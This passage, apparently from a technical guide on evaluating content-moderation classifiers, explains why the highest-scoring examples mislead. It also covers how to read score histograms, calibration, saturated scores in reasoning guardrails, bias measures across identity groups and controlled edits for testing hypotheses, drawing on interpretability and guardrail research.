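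Two of the three explanations for the illusion apply to classifiers with little change. Every corpus is narrow in some way, and reviewers see patterns even in random sets. The third, based on BERT's internal space, applies in part. Many classifiers compute the score by applying a final layer to a model's internal state. In the simplest case that layer is a single direction, so the highest-scoring messages will often be similar to each other. But this direction is learned in training, so it should correlate with harm much more consistently across corpora than a random direction would.

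Geirhos and colleagues provide some indirect evidence from an image classifier. They generated images that strongly activated its final units, each of which stands for a known class such as "cat". In each layer, they compared the activity produced by real images of a class with the activity produced by the generated image for that class and by real images of other classes. Through roughly the first two-thirds of the layers, both comparisons showed about equally little similarity. So an extreme example can be atypical even when the output's meaning is known. Generated images can be much stranger than anything in a real corpus, though, so the result is a stronger warning about messages invented to get a high score than about the highest-scoring real messages.

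A trained classifier's highest-scoring examples are good evidence that it detects some harm, but weak evidence of how it does so. Bolukbasi and colleagues didn't test a content classifier, so we don't know how misleading these examples are for one.

### Descriptions that are too narrow

More recent experiments measure how much a description misses when it is based only on the top examples. They use sparse autoencoders, networks that convert a language model's internal state into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of which are zero for any given text. Each number is called a feature, and it is active when it isn't zero. Researchers rank texts by how strongly they activate a feature and ask a language model to describe what the top texts have in common.

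*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2025) compared descriptions based on the top texts with descriptions based on the whole range of activation. For each of more than 500 features, a language model wrote a description from 40 texts that activated the feature. Another model used the description to judge 100 other texts that activated the feature and 100 that didn't. The active texts included ten from each tenth of the range, so weak activations counted as much as strong ones.

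Descriptions based on the top texts wrongly accepted fewer inactive texts than descriptions based on the whole range, but they missed more active ones, especially those with weak activation. The overall difference was small. Median accuracy was 72% for descriptions from the top texts and 74% for those from the whole range, compared with 51% for a description chosen at random. In a test of whether the right words were marked in each text, the medians were 73% and 77%. Descriptions from the top texts did slightly better in a third test, which compared the embeddings of descriptions and texts.

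Features varied widely around these medians. One feature's top texts were about buffers, in the sense of things that separate or protect. Weaker activations came from "buff", "buffs" and the television character Buffy, which suggests that the feature responded partly to spelling. The description written from the top texts was 74% accurate, compared with 93% for the one written from the whole range. The result was reversed for another feature, whose top texts were clearly about food, often leftovers. The description from those texts was 89% accurate. With texts from the whole range, the language model wrote a vague description about prepositions and articles, which was only 54% accurate.

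Paulo and colleagues point out that testing only the most active texts would have hidden the loss of sensitivity. Similarly, with a content classifier, a hypothesis drawn from the 50 highest-scoring messages will usually look good on the next 50.

Generated examples may make descriptions even narrower. In *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (2026), a model generated texts designed to activate a feature strongly. Descriptions based on these texts matched only 38% of the other texts that activated the feature, compared with 71% for descriptions based on a different source of examples. They were better at excluding texts that didn't activate the feature, so the trade-off is in the same direction as in the experiment by Paulo and colleagues, but much larger.

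Top examples can also lead to descriptions that are too broad, because the same examples can fit both a broad description and a narrow one. In one case from *SAEExplainer* (2026), an existing description linked a feature to instructions for web development. Texts written from that description didn't activate the feature at all, because it responded to one programming language, Dart. Another feature was described as "third-person singular verbs" but responded to the word "Hates" in film titles. Both cases were chosen to show the advantages of the paper's own method, so they don't indicate how common the problem is.

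### Similar texts that get no response

Even a correct description of a feature's highest-scoring texts can mislead readers about how reliably the feature responds to similar texts. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) measured this reliability in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*. For each feature, they collected 15 short texts that activated it, ten of them from its highest-scoring texts. They then asked GPT-4.1-mini to write ten new texts with the same properties, and defined sensitivity as the share of the new texts that activated the feature.

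Most features did well. But of 1,347 features that scored at least 0.9 on a standard test of how easy they were to interpret, 82 (about 6%) responded to half or fewer of the new texts they appeared to cover, and 23 responded to a fifth or fewer. Average sensitivity also fell as the number of features grew, from 0.92–0.94 with about 65,000 features to 0.85–0.87 with a million.

The new texts might have been bad imitations, so Tian and colleagues had people compare some of them with the originals, without saying which were generated. People rated 79% of the generated texts that had failed to activate a feature as indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 83% of real texts that did activate it. The tests left out rare features and those that depended on longer passages, so they don't show how sensitive such features are.

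Shi and colleagues describe one way such gaps arise. A feature for words beginning with S may look clear from its top examples, yet stay inactive on the word "short" because another feature covers that word. Content classifiers can have gaps for other reasons, such as a lack of training examples, but the top examples don't reveal those either. Even when the top examples are full of threats to shoot someone, a threat that any reviewer would consider equivalent may score 0.1. The reader can find such messages by searching the unflagged items for texts that resemble the top examples.

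### The middle of the range is less tidy

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, tested whether people could recognise what activates a feature without a written description. They used the same kind of intruder test as Otey and colleagues, with four texts that activated a feature to a similar degree and one that didn't activate it. They took the test themselves on 56 features and were right 65% of the time overall, compared with 20% for guessing. They were right 78% of the time when the four texts were among those that activated the feature most strongly.

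They also gave a language model five texts that all activated the feature and had it look for the one from a different part of the activation range. It found a weakly activating text among strong ones 51% of the time, but a strong one among weak ones only about 13% of the time, which is worse than guessing. Weakly activating texts apparently had so little obvious in common that a strongly activating one didn't stand out.

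Someone who reads only the highest-scoring examples is likely to think that a feature, or a classifier, is more consistent than it is. Texts that activated a feature more weakly were still informative, since people and models could usually tell them from texts that did not activate it, with accuracy well above chance.

### Sampling every score band

The reader can avoid this problem by reading a random sample from each part of the score range. The bands used so far put all 6,000 flagged messages together, so the reader needs to divide them further, for instance into ten groups of 600 ordered by score. Reading 20 random messages from each group means reading 200. In the weapon example, about 17 of the 20 messages from the top group would mention a weapon, and none of the correct detections in the other nine groups would. The reader would learn that weapons explain the highest scores and that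 something else explains the rest. Reading the 200 highest-scoring messages would take as long but reveal only the weapons.

The sample should also include examples below the threshold, both from 0.1 to 0.5 and from the lowest scores. If a property becomes steadily more common as scores rise, it is probably related to the score across the whole range. If it appears only among the highest scores, it may be one cue among many.

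The evidence for this remedy is good but modest. Paulo and colleagues gained only about two percentage points on average in the main test by using the whole range, and the food example shows that a mixed sample can obscure a pattern that is obvious in the highest-scoring examples. It makes sense to list the bands separately, describe each one, and only then check whether a single explanation covers them all.

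### Random sets and low-scoring lookalikes

People find patterns in random sets, so a team needs to know how often its reviewers do this. It can prepare several sets of ten messages from the top 500, several from all flagged messages, and several from the whole corpus. Two reviewers look at the sets in mixed order, without knowing where each came from, and write down any property that at least three messages share. In the weapon example, every set from the top 500 would show the weapon pattern, while a random set of ten flagged messages would contain three or more such messages only about 4% of the time. If reviewers reported some other pattern equally often in the top-500 sets and the flagged sets, that pattern would not be specific to the highest scores.

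A stricter control uses a random direction, as Bolukbasi and colleagues did. The team embeds the messages with an ordinary sentence model, ranks them along a random direction in the embeddings, and includes the top ten as another set. These messages will often be alike, even though the classifier's scores weren't used to select them. If reviewers find their patterns just as convincing as those in the highest-scoring messages, a set's coherence isn't evidence about the classifier.

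Automated evaluations also need a random baseline for comparison. Shi and colleagues report that sparse autoencoders whose directions had barely changed from their random starting values scored close to fully trained ones on several standard tests, so a high score on such a test means little without that comparison.

Random low-scoring messages are useful but limited comparisons. Paulo and colleagues note that random inactive texts are so varied that a particular word rarely appears in them, so they can't show whether a feature responds to the word in general or only in certain contexts. For the weapon hypothesis, a random sample of unflagged messages might not mention knives at all. Searching for low-scoring messages that do mention knives would be a better test. If there are hundreds, in recipes and camping advice, the word alone isn't enough to produce a high score.

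### Repeating the reading on a second corpus

Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing any interpretation on more than one dataset, and part of their analysis shows why. They divided each corpus into five groups by a neuron's activation and counted how often 915 common words appeared in each group. Within a single corpus, a word's frequency rose or fell steadily from group to group for 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. But only 1.9% of the pairs showed a steady trend in all four corpora.

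Most of the trends in any one corpus were therefore real but specific to that corpus. The 1.9% that held in all four corpora is far more than chance would produce, so some neurons do have a consistent relationship with certain words. Checking a second corpus helps separate the two kinds of trend.

With a content classifier, the second corpus might come from another platform, language or month. Someone who can't get new items scored can divide the existing list by source or date and read the parts separately, though this is a weaker test because the parts may be similar. If the highest-scoring items show different patterns in the two corpora, the classifier may respond to both patterns, with each corpus showing whichever is more common in it. For example, if the highest-scoring messages are about weapons in one corpus and threaten to reveal private photographs in the other, the reader should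 check how both kinds of message score in each corpus.

### What the top examples are good for

The top of the list is still a sensible place to look for ideas. Geirhos and colleagues recommend their generated images for exploring a network but not for confirming a claim about it, and the same rule suits top-ranked messages. The food example shows that the strongest cases can reveal a pattern that is hard to see in a broader sample. A hypothesis drawn from the top of the list then needs a test on items that weren't used to form it.

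Top examples can also expose gross faults quickly. If the ten highest-scoring messages are all copies of a harmless newsletter, a team can see that something is wrong without careful sampling. And if the team can review only 50 messages today, it will usually find the largest number of harmful messages by reviewing those with the highest scores.

Claims about only the highest-scoring messages are safe too. In the weapon example, the reader can correctly report that the 50 highest-scoring messages all mention a weapon. To claim that the classifier mainly detects weapons, the reader also needs to look at messages from the rest of the score range.

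## What the distribution of scores shows

Samples from each score band show what kinds of messages get each score, and a histogram shows how many messages fall in each range of scores. The histogram covers every message the classifier scored and needs no labels, so it takes little work to draw before any reading starts.

### Drawing the histogram

An ordinary histogram is nearly useless for studying harmful content because almost everything scores close to zero. Suppose someone plots the example corpus in ten bars of equal width. The first bar holds 980,000 messages, and the 6,000 flagged ones are spread across five others. If the first bar is 10 cm tall, those five average about a tenth of a millimetre.

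Plotting the counts on a logarithmic axis, where each step multiplies the count by ten, makes the small bars visible. A bar of 1,200 messages is then about half as tall as the bar of 980,000. But large differences look small, so bars of 500,000 and 980,000 messages are almost the same height.

The score axis needs stretching as well, and the usual way is to convert each score p to log-odds:

log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

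On a log-odds axis, a score of 0.5 becomes 0, 0.99 becomes 4.6 and 0.9999 becomes 9.2. The last two scores are indistinguishable on an ordinary axis, although a calibrated classifier would be wrong about one item in 100 at 0.99 and one in 10,000 at 0.9999. If the classifier works by comparing the words "unsafe" and "safe", the log-odds are u − s, the model's raw value for "unsafe" minus its raw value for "safe". *Reasoning's Razor* (Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) used this axis to examine the extreme scores that a language model gave to safe and unsafe items.

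Scores of exactly 0 or 1 have no finite log-odds, so the reader should count them separately and write the counts at the edges of the plot. Rounding also produces spikes that carry no information about the messages. If a service returns four decimal places, for example, its lowest nonzero scores pile up at log-odds of −9.2, −8.5 and −8.1.

When labels are available, it helps to plot harmful and harmless items as separate curves, each as a share of its own total. Otherwise the 5,000 harmful messages would be too few to see next to the 995,000 harmless ones. The labelled items must come from a random sample, or from random samples within score bands, weighted by each band's size. Most of the harmful messages a team already knows about are ones the classifier flagged, so a curve drawn from those would make the classifier look much better than it is.

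Drawing a separate histogram for each language, topic, source or group of users is also useful, because a shape in the combined plot may come entirely from one of them.

### Shapes and their rival explanations

A very good classifier would produce two separated peaks, one near 0 and one near 1. So would a mediocre classifier that always gives extreme scores, or one that has merely learned to tell apart two sources in the corpus, such as a news site and a forum for insults. Plotting each source separately tests the last explanation, because each plot should have only one peak if it is correct. To decide between the other two, reviewers label a random sample from each peak. If only 60% of the high peak is harmful, the classifier is overconfident. The low peak needs a much larger sample because misses are rare there.

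Many scores between 0.3 and 0.7 may mean that the policy is unclear, that the messages are unfamiliar to the classifier, or that the classifier ranks messages well but uses a narrow range of numbers. If two reviewers often disagree about a sample of these messages, the policy is at least part of the problem. If they agree, and messages scored 0.7 are harmful much more often than messages scored 0.3, the classifier is ranking them usefully. If the harmful share is about the same at both scores, the classifier can't tell harmful messages from harmless ones in this range.

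A spike at a single value often comes from copies of one message, which are easy to recognise after opening a few. If the items are unrelated but have exactly the same score, the value may be a default, like the zeros that OpenAI's moderation model gives images in its text-only categories, or the result of a failed request. Sending a few of the items again will show whether a temporary failure caused the spike. The scores may also come from a language model that tends to give round numbers, in which case other round numbers should have spikes too.

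If all the scores fall on a few discrete values, the reader can list each value with its count. Values at every multiple of 0.01 suggest that the scores were rounded before export. Multiples of one fifth suggest an average of five yes-or-no votes. An irregular set such as 0.7, 0.85 and 0.95 is typical of a model that generates its confidence score as text. Asking for the unrounded output shows whether the scores were rounded, since only rounded scores have more decimals to recover.

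A small lump of high scores among messages labelled harmless may come from a shared cue that misleads the classifier, from wrong labels, or from many versions of one text. After removing near-duplicates, the team can ask a second reviewer to label a random sample from the lump without seeing the scores or the first labels. If the second reviewer also finds the messages harmless, the team can look for what they have in common and check how often low-scoring messages share it. Editing the suspected cue out of a few messages and scoring them again tests more directly whether it raises the scores.

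A shift in the score distribution between months is hard to interpret because the classifier, the harmful content and the harmless content may all have changed. The simplest precaution is to keep a few thousand messages and score them again every month. If their scores change, someone has changed the model, its prompt or the way the system prepares the text. Someone who can't submit messages to the classifier can compare the scores of texts that appear in both months, such as repeated advertisements.

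If those scores stay the same, the content has changed. Suppose the number of flagged messages rises from 6,000 one month to 9,000 the next, and reviewers label a random sample of the second month's flags. If 67% are harmful, as before, the classifier is now catching about 6,000 harmful messages instead of 4,000. If only 44% are harmful, it is still catching about 4,000, and the additional flags are false alarms on some new kind of harmless content.

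### Scores piled up at the ends

Two sharp peaks in the scores can cause problems even when the classifier is usually right. A team that wants fewer false alarms raises the threshold, which works only if the false alarms score lower than the correct detections. Suppose 2% of harmless messages score exactly 1. Every threshold up to 1 flags all of them, so the team can't get the false alarm rate below 2% without switching the classifier off.

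Chegini and colleagues found a version of this problem in classifiers that reason before they answer. They trained Llama-3-8B, a language model, to detect unsafe prompts and responses, and tested it on nine benchmark datasets with and without written reasoning. In both modes, they calculated the score from the probabilities of the label words. With reasoning and the usual threshold of 0.5, the classifier caught 76.9% of unsafe items and wrongly flagged 15.3% of safe ones. When they raised the threshold until it flagged at most 1% of safe items, it caught 13.8% of unsafe ones, compared with 40.0% for the same model without reasoning.

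Reasoning usually improved accuracy across the models tested, so someone comparing only accuracy would have chosen the mode that did worse at a strict threshold. The reason is visible in the histograms. With reasoning, most scores were below 0.1 or above 0.9, including the scores for wrong answers. Without it, many scores were between 0.3 and 0.7, and wrong answers tended to have less extreme scores. Scores spread across the middle of the range can therefore be more useful than scores concentrated near 0 and 1.

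Chegini and colleagues also cut off the reasoning after each word or part of a word and read the score there. For one safe message, the estimated chance of being unsafe rose from 9% to 99%. The average score of all the false alarms rose similarly. Some of that rise is due to selection, because a safe item counts as a false alarm only if its score ends up high. The comparison between the two modes is stronger evidence that reasoning pushes scores to the extremes.

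Na (2026) reports a more extreme case in *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*. The paper introduces ResponseGuard, which screens a chatbot's answers to text and images in a single step, and compares it with a classifier that writes out its reasoning first. For the reasoning classifier, 99.8% of scores were at zero or one. When its false alarm rate was limited to 1%, it kept only about a tenth of its recall. Na tested one reasoning classifier on one family of benchmarks, and ResponseGuard uses a different underlying model, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning as well as the experiment by Chegini and colleagues does.

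Limiting the false-positive rate to 1% would still allow 9,950 false alarms in the example corpus, almost twice the number of harmful messages. The example classifier's rate is already lower, at 0.2%. When harm is this rare, the useful thresholds are at very high scores, where a saturated classifier is least able to tell messages apart.

The damage from reasoning varies with the task. On CovidQA, a dataset for checking whether answers about Covid-19 match their sources, the language model QwQ-32B had 70.6% recall at a 1% false alarm rate with reasoning and 26.6% without. The model already made few false alarms on this dataset. Averaging the scores from the two modes raised recall to 79.2%, and across the fact-checking datasets the average generally matched or beat the better mode. Chegini and colleagues also told models to answer "unsafe" only if they were at least 90% certain. For QwQ-32B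 with reasoning, this raised recall on a set of chatbot prompts from 21.5% to 40.1%, though reasoning still did worse overall than answering directly.

Averaging verdicts over several runs of reasoning may not spread the scores out much. When Na had the reasoning classifier generate new reasoning for the same text, the verdict changed only 2.5% of the time, so most texts would still average zero or one.

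### Scores with only a few levels

A related problem is that language models asked to state a number can use very few distinct values. The model in the experiment by Merdjanovska and colleagues gave only eight distinct confidence values. In *ConformalGuard*, Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026) measured how this affects the choice of threshold. They scored 39,935 emails, some legitimate and some phishing or spam, with three classifiers. A BERT model trained for the task produced 1,176 distinct scores. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o, which were only prompted, produced 11 and 10, and neither gave any email a score between 0.3 and 0.7.

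The researchers chose each threshold on one set of emails, aiming for at most 1% false alarms, and then measured the false alarm rate on another set. BERT stayed within the target at 0.8%, but Claude reached 4.0%. They also tried two standard ways of recalibrating the scores, but neither changed any decisions for Claude or GPT-4o. Recalibration gives each score level a new number but keeps the levels in the same order, and it can't separate two emails that share a level.

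They then set the threshold more cautiously, using 2,000 emails known to be legitimate. For a new email with score s, they calculated

p = (1 + number of the 2,000 scoring s or higher) / 2,001

and flagged the email if p was at most 0.01. In other words, at most 19 of the 2,000 legitimate emails could score as high. This keeps the expected false-alarm rate at or below 1%, provided that new legitimate emails resemble the 2,000. Claude's false alarms fell to 0.8% and its recall from 93.8% to 87.5%. GPT-4o had no suitable level near the target, so its false alarms dropped to 0.1% and its recall from 88.7% to 56.4%.

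If a classifier gives only a few distinct scores, changing the target may not change the results. Claude's results were identical for targets of 1% and 5%. Averaging several runs can create scores in between. When Bista and colleagues ran GPT-4o with some randomness, a single run gave 33 distinct scores and a recall of 28.5%. The mean of three runs gave 105 distinct scores and a recall of 73.2%, with a false alarm rate close to 0.5% in both cases.

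The cautious method also depends on where the legitimate emails come from. When the researchers set BERT's threshold on emails from one archive and tested it on emails from another, the false alarm rate reached 2.1%. All these results are for email filtering with older general-purpose models, so the exact number of levels may differ for a content classifier.

Chegini and colleagues found a similar drawback in safety classification. Without reasoning, QwQ-32B caught 30.6% of unsafe items at a 1% false-alarm rate when they used the probabilities of the label words, but only 10.0% when they used its stated confidence. The two kinds of score ranked items in much the same order, but the stated numbers were too coarse to put the threshold where it was needed.

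### Calibration

To check a classifier's calibration, a team labels a random sample, divides it into bins by score, and compares the mean score in each bin with the share of messages that are harmful. The table shows this comparison for an invented sample of 1,000 messages.

| Mean score in bin | Messages | Harmful | Share harmful | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 800 | 16 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| 0.40 | 120 | 36 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
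| 0.90 | 80 | 56 | 0.70 | 0.20 |

Expected calibration error, or ECE, is the average gap, weighted by the number of messages in each bin:

ECE = (0.80 × 0.03) + (0.12 × 0.10) + (0.08 × 0.20) = 0.052

The average gap is therefore about 5 percentage points, although the gap among the highest scores is 20. ECE can be low even when small bins have large errors, and the small bins are often the ones that matter. ECE also doesn't measure whether a classifier can tell harmful messages from harmless ones. If a program gave every message in the example corpus a score of 0.005, its ECE would be zero, because 0.5% of the messages are harmful.

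Many classifiers are systematically overconfident, and dividing all the log-odds by one number, called the temperature, can correct much of this. Na reports that it reduced ResponseGuard's expected calibration error (ECE) from 4.3% to 1.5%. The division doesn't change the order of the items, so a threshold adjusted the same way flags exactly the same items.

*Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) compared the calibration of 13 classifiers on seven benchmark datasets. One was the paper's own LLaDA-Guard, which compares how well a text fits the label "unsafe" with how well it fits "safe". It had the lowest average expected calibration error (ECE), 8.8%. The largest version of Qwen3Guard was the best at ranking unsafe items above safe ones but had an ECE of 13.8%, so the classifier that ranks best is not necessarily the best calibrated.

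Lek and colleagues also counted the share of all test items that each classifier got wrong with more than 90% confidence. LLaDA-Guard made few such errors, while Qwen3Guard made substantially more. This measure is closer to what a moderation team cares about, because no sensible change to the threshold would correct an error at 0.97. ECE can miss large differences between classifiers. In their results, Llama Guard 4 had an ECE of 12.7%, slightly lower than Qwen3Guard's, but its average loss, the measure used earlier to sort errors, was 1.69 compared with 0.48. Loss rises steeply when a classifier is confidently wrong, so a modest number of extreme mistakes may account for the difference.

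A classifier can be well calibrated on one dataset and poorly calibrated on another. Granite Guardian 3.0 had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 3% on a set of chatbot responses and 65% on harmless prompts that sound dangerous, such as a question about killing a mosquito. A vendor's calibration figure is therefore weak evidence of how well calibrated the classifier will be on a customer's own messages.

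A change in prevalence alone is enough to spoil calibration. Suppose harmful and harmless messages keep their usual scores, but harmful ones become rarer. To restore calibration, the odds of each score, p / (1 − p), must shrink by the same factor as the odds that a random message is harmful. If prevalence falls from 0.5% to 0.04%, that factor is about 0.08. A score of 0.67 has odds of about 2, which shrink to 0.16, so the corrected score is 0.14. This matches the drop in precision in the first section.

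### Comparing groups

Comments that mention a particular group of people may score higher than other comments because more of them are abusive, or because the classifier treats the group's name as a sign of abuse. A plot of scores for all comments about the group can't distinguish these explanations. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) presents a public dataset of 1.8 million online comments. Reviewers judged 28% of those referring to homosexuality to be toxic, compared with 8% overall, so even an unbiased classifier would give them higher scores on average. A fair test compares harmless comments about the group with other harmless comments, and harmful ones with other harmful ones.

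Earlier measures, which the survey *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (2022) reviews, included differences in error rates at a fixed threshold. The result could change if someone picked a different threshold. Borkan and colleagues instead used the area under the curve, or AUC, which is the chance that a random harmful item scores higher than a random harmless one. They calculated it for three combinations of comments:

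- harmful and harmless comments that both mention the group
- harmless comments that mention the group and harmful comments that don't
- harmful comments that mention the group and harmless comments that don't

The middle combination reveals likely false alarms. Suppose two harmless comments about a group score 0.2 and 0.6, and two harmful comments about other things score 0.5 and 0.9. Three of the four possible pairs of a harmless and a harmful comment are in the right order, so the AUC is 0.75. No single threshold can get all four comments right, because the harmless comment at 0.6 scores higher than the harmful one at 0.5.

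A group's scores can also be too high without putting any pair in the wrong order. To detect this, Borkan and colleagues added the average equality gap. For harmless comments, it is one half minus the chance that a comment from outside the group scores higher than one about the group. It is zero if neither tends to score higher and 0.5 if comments about the group always score higher. The table gives their results for simulated scores.

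| The group's scores compared with the rest | AUC within the group | AUC, group's harmless against others' harmful | Equality gap, harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly higher | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.42 |
| Much higher | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.50 |
| Harmful and harmless overlap | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.48 |
| More spread out, no overlap | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.02 |

None of the measures detects the last pattern, though it is obvious in a histogram. Whether it matters depends on the threshold. If the threshold is low, some of the group's harmless comments may score above it because of the wider spread.

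Borkan and colleagues tried the measures on two versions of Perspective, using 77,000 short artificial sentences. In the older version, harmless sentences with the word "homosexual" had an AUC of 0.43 against other toxic sentences, so they scored higher than the toxic ones more often than not. The developers then added training data to reduce the problem, and in the newer version the AUC was 0.91, so most of the wrong orderings were gone. But the equality gap only fell from 0.50 to 0.45, which means harmless sentences with that word still nearly always scored higher than other harmless sentences. On real comments, the improvement was mostly limited to short ones.

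Later researchers applied the same measures more widely. *Detecting Cross-Geographic Biases in Toxicity Modeling on Social Media* (2021) treats each of 120 terms as its own subgroup. *Entropy-based Attention Regularization Frees Unintended Bias Mitigation from Lists* (2022) reports averages across identity terms, which are easier to compare between models but can hide one badly treated group. *Distribution-Free Statistical Dispersion Control for Societal Applications* (2023) calibrates a toxicity model's scores with a single scaling factor, chosen using measures of fairness between groups.

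Scores may also need to be examined separately for each topic. Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026), in *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, built a detector that scores how unusual a prompt is compared with safe ones. When they sorted prompts into clusters, the unsafe prompts were concentrated in a few of them. They could then adjust the scores for each cluster with a small labelled set. A team can look for the same pattern in a content classifier's scores by plotting each topic separately, although the detector in this paper wasn't a trained content classifier.

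### Estimating misses from the scores alone

If the scores are calibrated, the histogram gives an estimate of the misses without anyone reading a message. A thousand unflagged messages scored 0.02 should include about 20 harmful ones. Adding up all the unflagged scores gives the total:

expected misses = sum of the scores below the threshold

In the example corpus, the formula would give between 2,200 and 24,000 misses, depending on where scores fall within the bands, while the true number is 1,000. The 14,000 messages scoring from 0.1 to 0.5 contribute at least 1,400 to the estimate, but only 700 are harmful. The 80,000 messages from 0.01 to 0.1 contribute at least 800, but only 200 are harmful. The 900,000 messages below 0.01 could contribute as much as 9,000.

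*Calibrate-Extrapolate* (2024) proposes a method for estimating prevalence from classifiers that researchers can't look inside. It describes adding up raw scores as naive, and instead starts by calibrating the scores on the data in question. It applies the method to toxic comments about news topics on Reddit, Twitter/X and YouTube, estimating their prevalence repeatedly over time. Each estimate for a new period assumes that something from the calibration still holds, so a change in the classifier or the content can undermine it.

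Even calibration on the right data may not be accurate enough for the lowest scores. Suppose a team has corrected the scores in the example corpus, and the two middle bands correctly add up to 900 misses. The estimated total then depends on the mean score of the 900,000 messages in the lowest band.

| Mean corrected score, lowest band | Misses in that band | Total misses | Estimated recall | ECE from this band |
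|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 900 | 82% | 0.01% |
| 0.00011 (correct) | 100 | 1,000 | 80% | 0% |
| 0.001 | 900 | 1,800 | 69% | 0.08% |
| 0.005 | 4,500 | 5,400 | 43% | 0.44% |

In the last row, an error of less than half a percentage point multiplies the estimated misses by more than five. Most people would consider an ECE of 0.44% excellent, since ResponseGuard's was 1.5% after correction. With an ECE of 1.5%, the estimated number of harmful messages in a million could be wrong by up to 15,000, three times the actual number.

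It's also difficult to confirm that the messages in the lowest band are harmless. If reviewers read 1,000 random messages from it and find nothing harmful, the true rate could still plausibly be 0.3%, or 2,700 misses. For this reason, estimates of recall usually use carefully designed samples of labelled messages.

The sum is more useful for the middle of the range, where reviewers can find enough harmful messages to check the calibration. It can also show change over time. If the corrected scores between 0.1 and 0.5 add up to 700 one month and 1,400 the next, something worth investigating has probably happened, even if neither number is exact.

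### Fitting curves to the scores

A mixture model tries to separate harmful from harmless messages using only the shape of the histogram. It assumes that the scores come from two overlapping curves. With x for the log-odds, h for the harmful curve, g for the harmless curve and π for prevalence, the combined curve is

f(x) = π h(x) + (1 − π) g(x)

The analyst chooses a family of curves, often normal (bell-shaped) ones, and a program adjusts π, h and g until f fits the histogram. The estimated number of misses is the number of messages times π times the share of the harmful curve below the threshold.

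This avoids the need for calibrated scores, but the analyst has to assume the shape of the curves. When harm is rare, a slightly wrong harmless curve causes a large error. Suppose the harmless curve is normal and gives exactly the right number of harmless messages above 0.01 and above 0.1 in the example corpus. Its mean is then −8.3 and its standard deviation is 2.8. It puts about 1,620 harmless messages above 0.5, but there are 2,000. The model will count the other 380 as harmful. They are only 0.04% of the harmless messages, but they would add nearly 10% to the 4,000 correct detections.

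The method also assumes that each curve corresponds to one kind of message. In a real corpus, insults, threats and quoted abuse might each form a separate cluster of scores, and a program set to fit two curves may group the quoted abuse with the threats. If the scores take only ten values, or almost all fall at zero or one, the distribution has too little shape for curves to be fitted reliably.

The most serious limitation is that the distribution of scores can't reveal harmful messages to which the classifier doesn't respond at all. Suppose the classifier has never learned a certain language, and 1,000 threats in that language get the same scores as ordinary conversation. They lie inside the harmless peak and don't change its shape, so the model counts them as harmless however well its curves fit the histogram.

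An analyst who uses a mixture model should therefore fit several families of curves and compare the estimates. If normal curves give 1,000 misses and curves with longer tails give 3,000, and both match the histogram equally well, the estimate depends on the choice of curve. Close agreement would be more reassuring, but the estimates would still leave out threats whose scores fall within the harmless peak.

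## Testing a hypothesis about what the classifier responds to

Suppose someone reads a hate speech classifier's false alarms and notices that most of them mention immigrants, Muslims or gay people. They hypothesize that the classifier reacts to identity words (names for groups of people) and not to hostility. Testing this requires new messages, including some that contain only an identity word or only hostility. More examples from the same list can't confirm the hypothesis, because the reader chose it to fit those messages and it would fit them even if it were wrong. Many of the messages may also quote or describe hostility, and those that do can't show whether the identity word or the hostility raised the score.

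### Making the claim specific enough to fail

*Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) argues that people who study neural networks trust their intuitions about individual examples too much. One of its cases is the saliency map, a picture meant to highlight the parts of an image that mattered to a network's decision. The paper cites an experiment in which many saliency methods produced nearly the same maps after researchers had reset all the network's trained values. Many of the maps also resembled the output of a simple edge detector. People notice edges too, so the maps looked convincing even if they had nothing to do with the network.

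Their main remedy is to make claims that a result could contradict. They strengthen a vague hypothesis about neurons step by step, and the claim about identity words can be strengthened the same way.

| Strength | Hypothesis | Comment |
|---|---|---|
| Very weak | Identity words are central to how the classifier works. | No result would clearly contradict it. |
| Weak | Some false alarms will contain identity words. | This would be true of almost any classifier, since harmless messages often contain such words. |
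| Average | Adding an identity word to a harmless sentence will raise its score. | An experiment could show that this is false. |
| Strong | Replacing an occupation with an identity word will raise the score about as much in friendly sentences as in hostile ones. If the classifier responds to hostility towards groups, the rise will be much larger in the hostile sentences. | It names a rival explanation and a result that would favour it. |

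Leavitt and Morcos also advise people to be more sceptical of an explanation the more intuitive it feels. A team can avoid accepting an explanation just because it feels intuitive by writing down, before it looks at any scores, how large a rise would count as support.

### Changing one feature at a time

A controlled edit changes only one feature of a message, so a difference in score is probably due to that feature. Testing the strong hypothesis requires four sentences, which pair each of two subjects with each of two descriptions. The table shows invented scores from three imaginary classifiers. The policy forbids hostility towards groups such as immigrants, so only the last sentence is harmful.

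| Sentence | Reacts to identity words | Reacts to hostility | Reacts to the combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyers are kind. | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Immigrants are kind. | 0.60 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Lawyers are selfish. | 0.04 | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| Immigrants are selfish. | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

All three classifiers give the last sentence 0.80, so someone who read only the highest-scoring messages couldn't tell them apart. Their scores on the two middle sentences distinguish them.

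Comparing log-odds is better than comparing raw scores, because scores can't rise above 1. Adding 2 to the log-odds raises a score of 0.10 to 0.45, but a score of 0.90 only to 0.985. In the classifier that reacts to identity words, replacing "lawyers" with "immigrants" adds 4.3 to the log-odds of the friendly sentence and 4.6 to those of the hostile one. In the classifier that reacts to the combination, the same replacement adds 0.7 for the friendly sentence and 4.3 for the hostile one.

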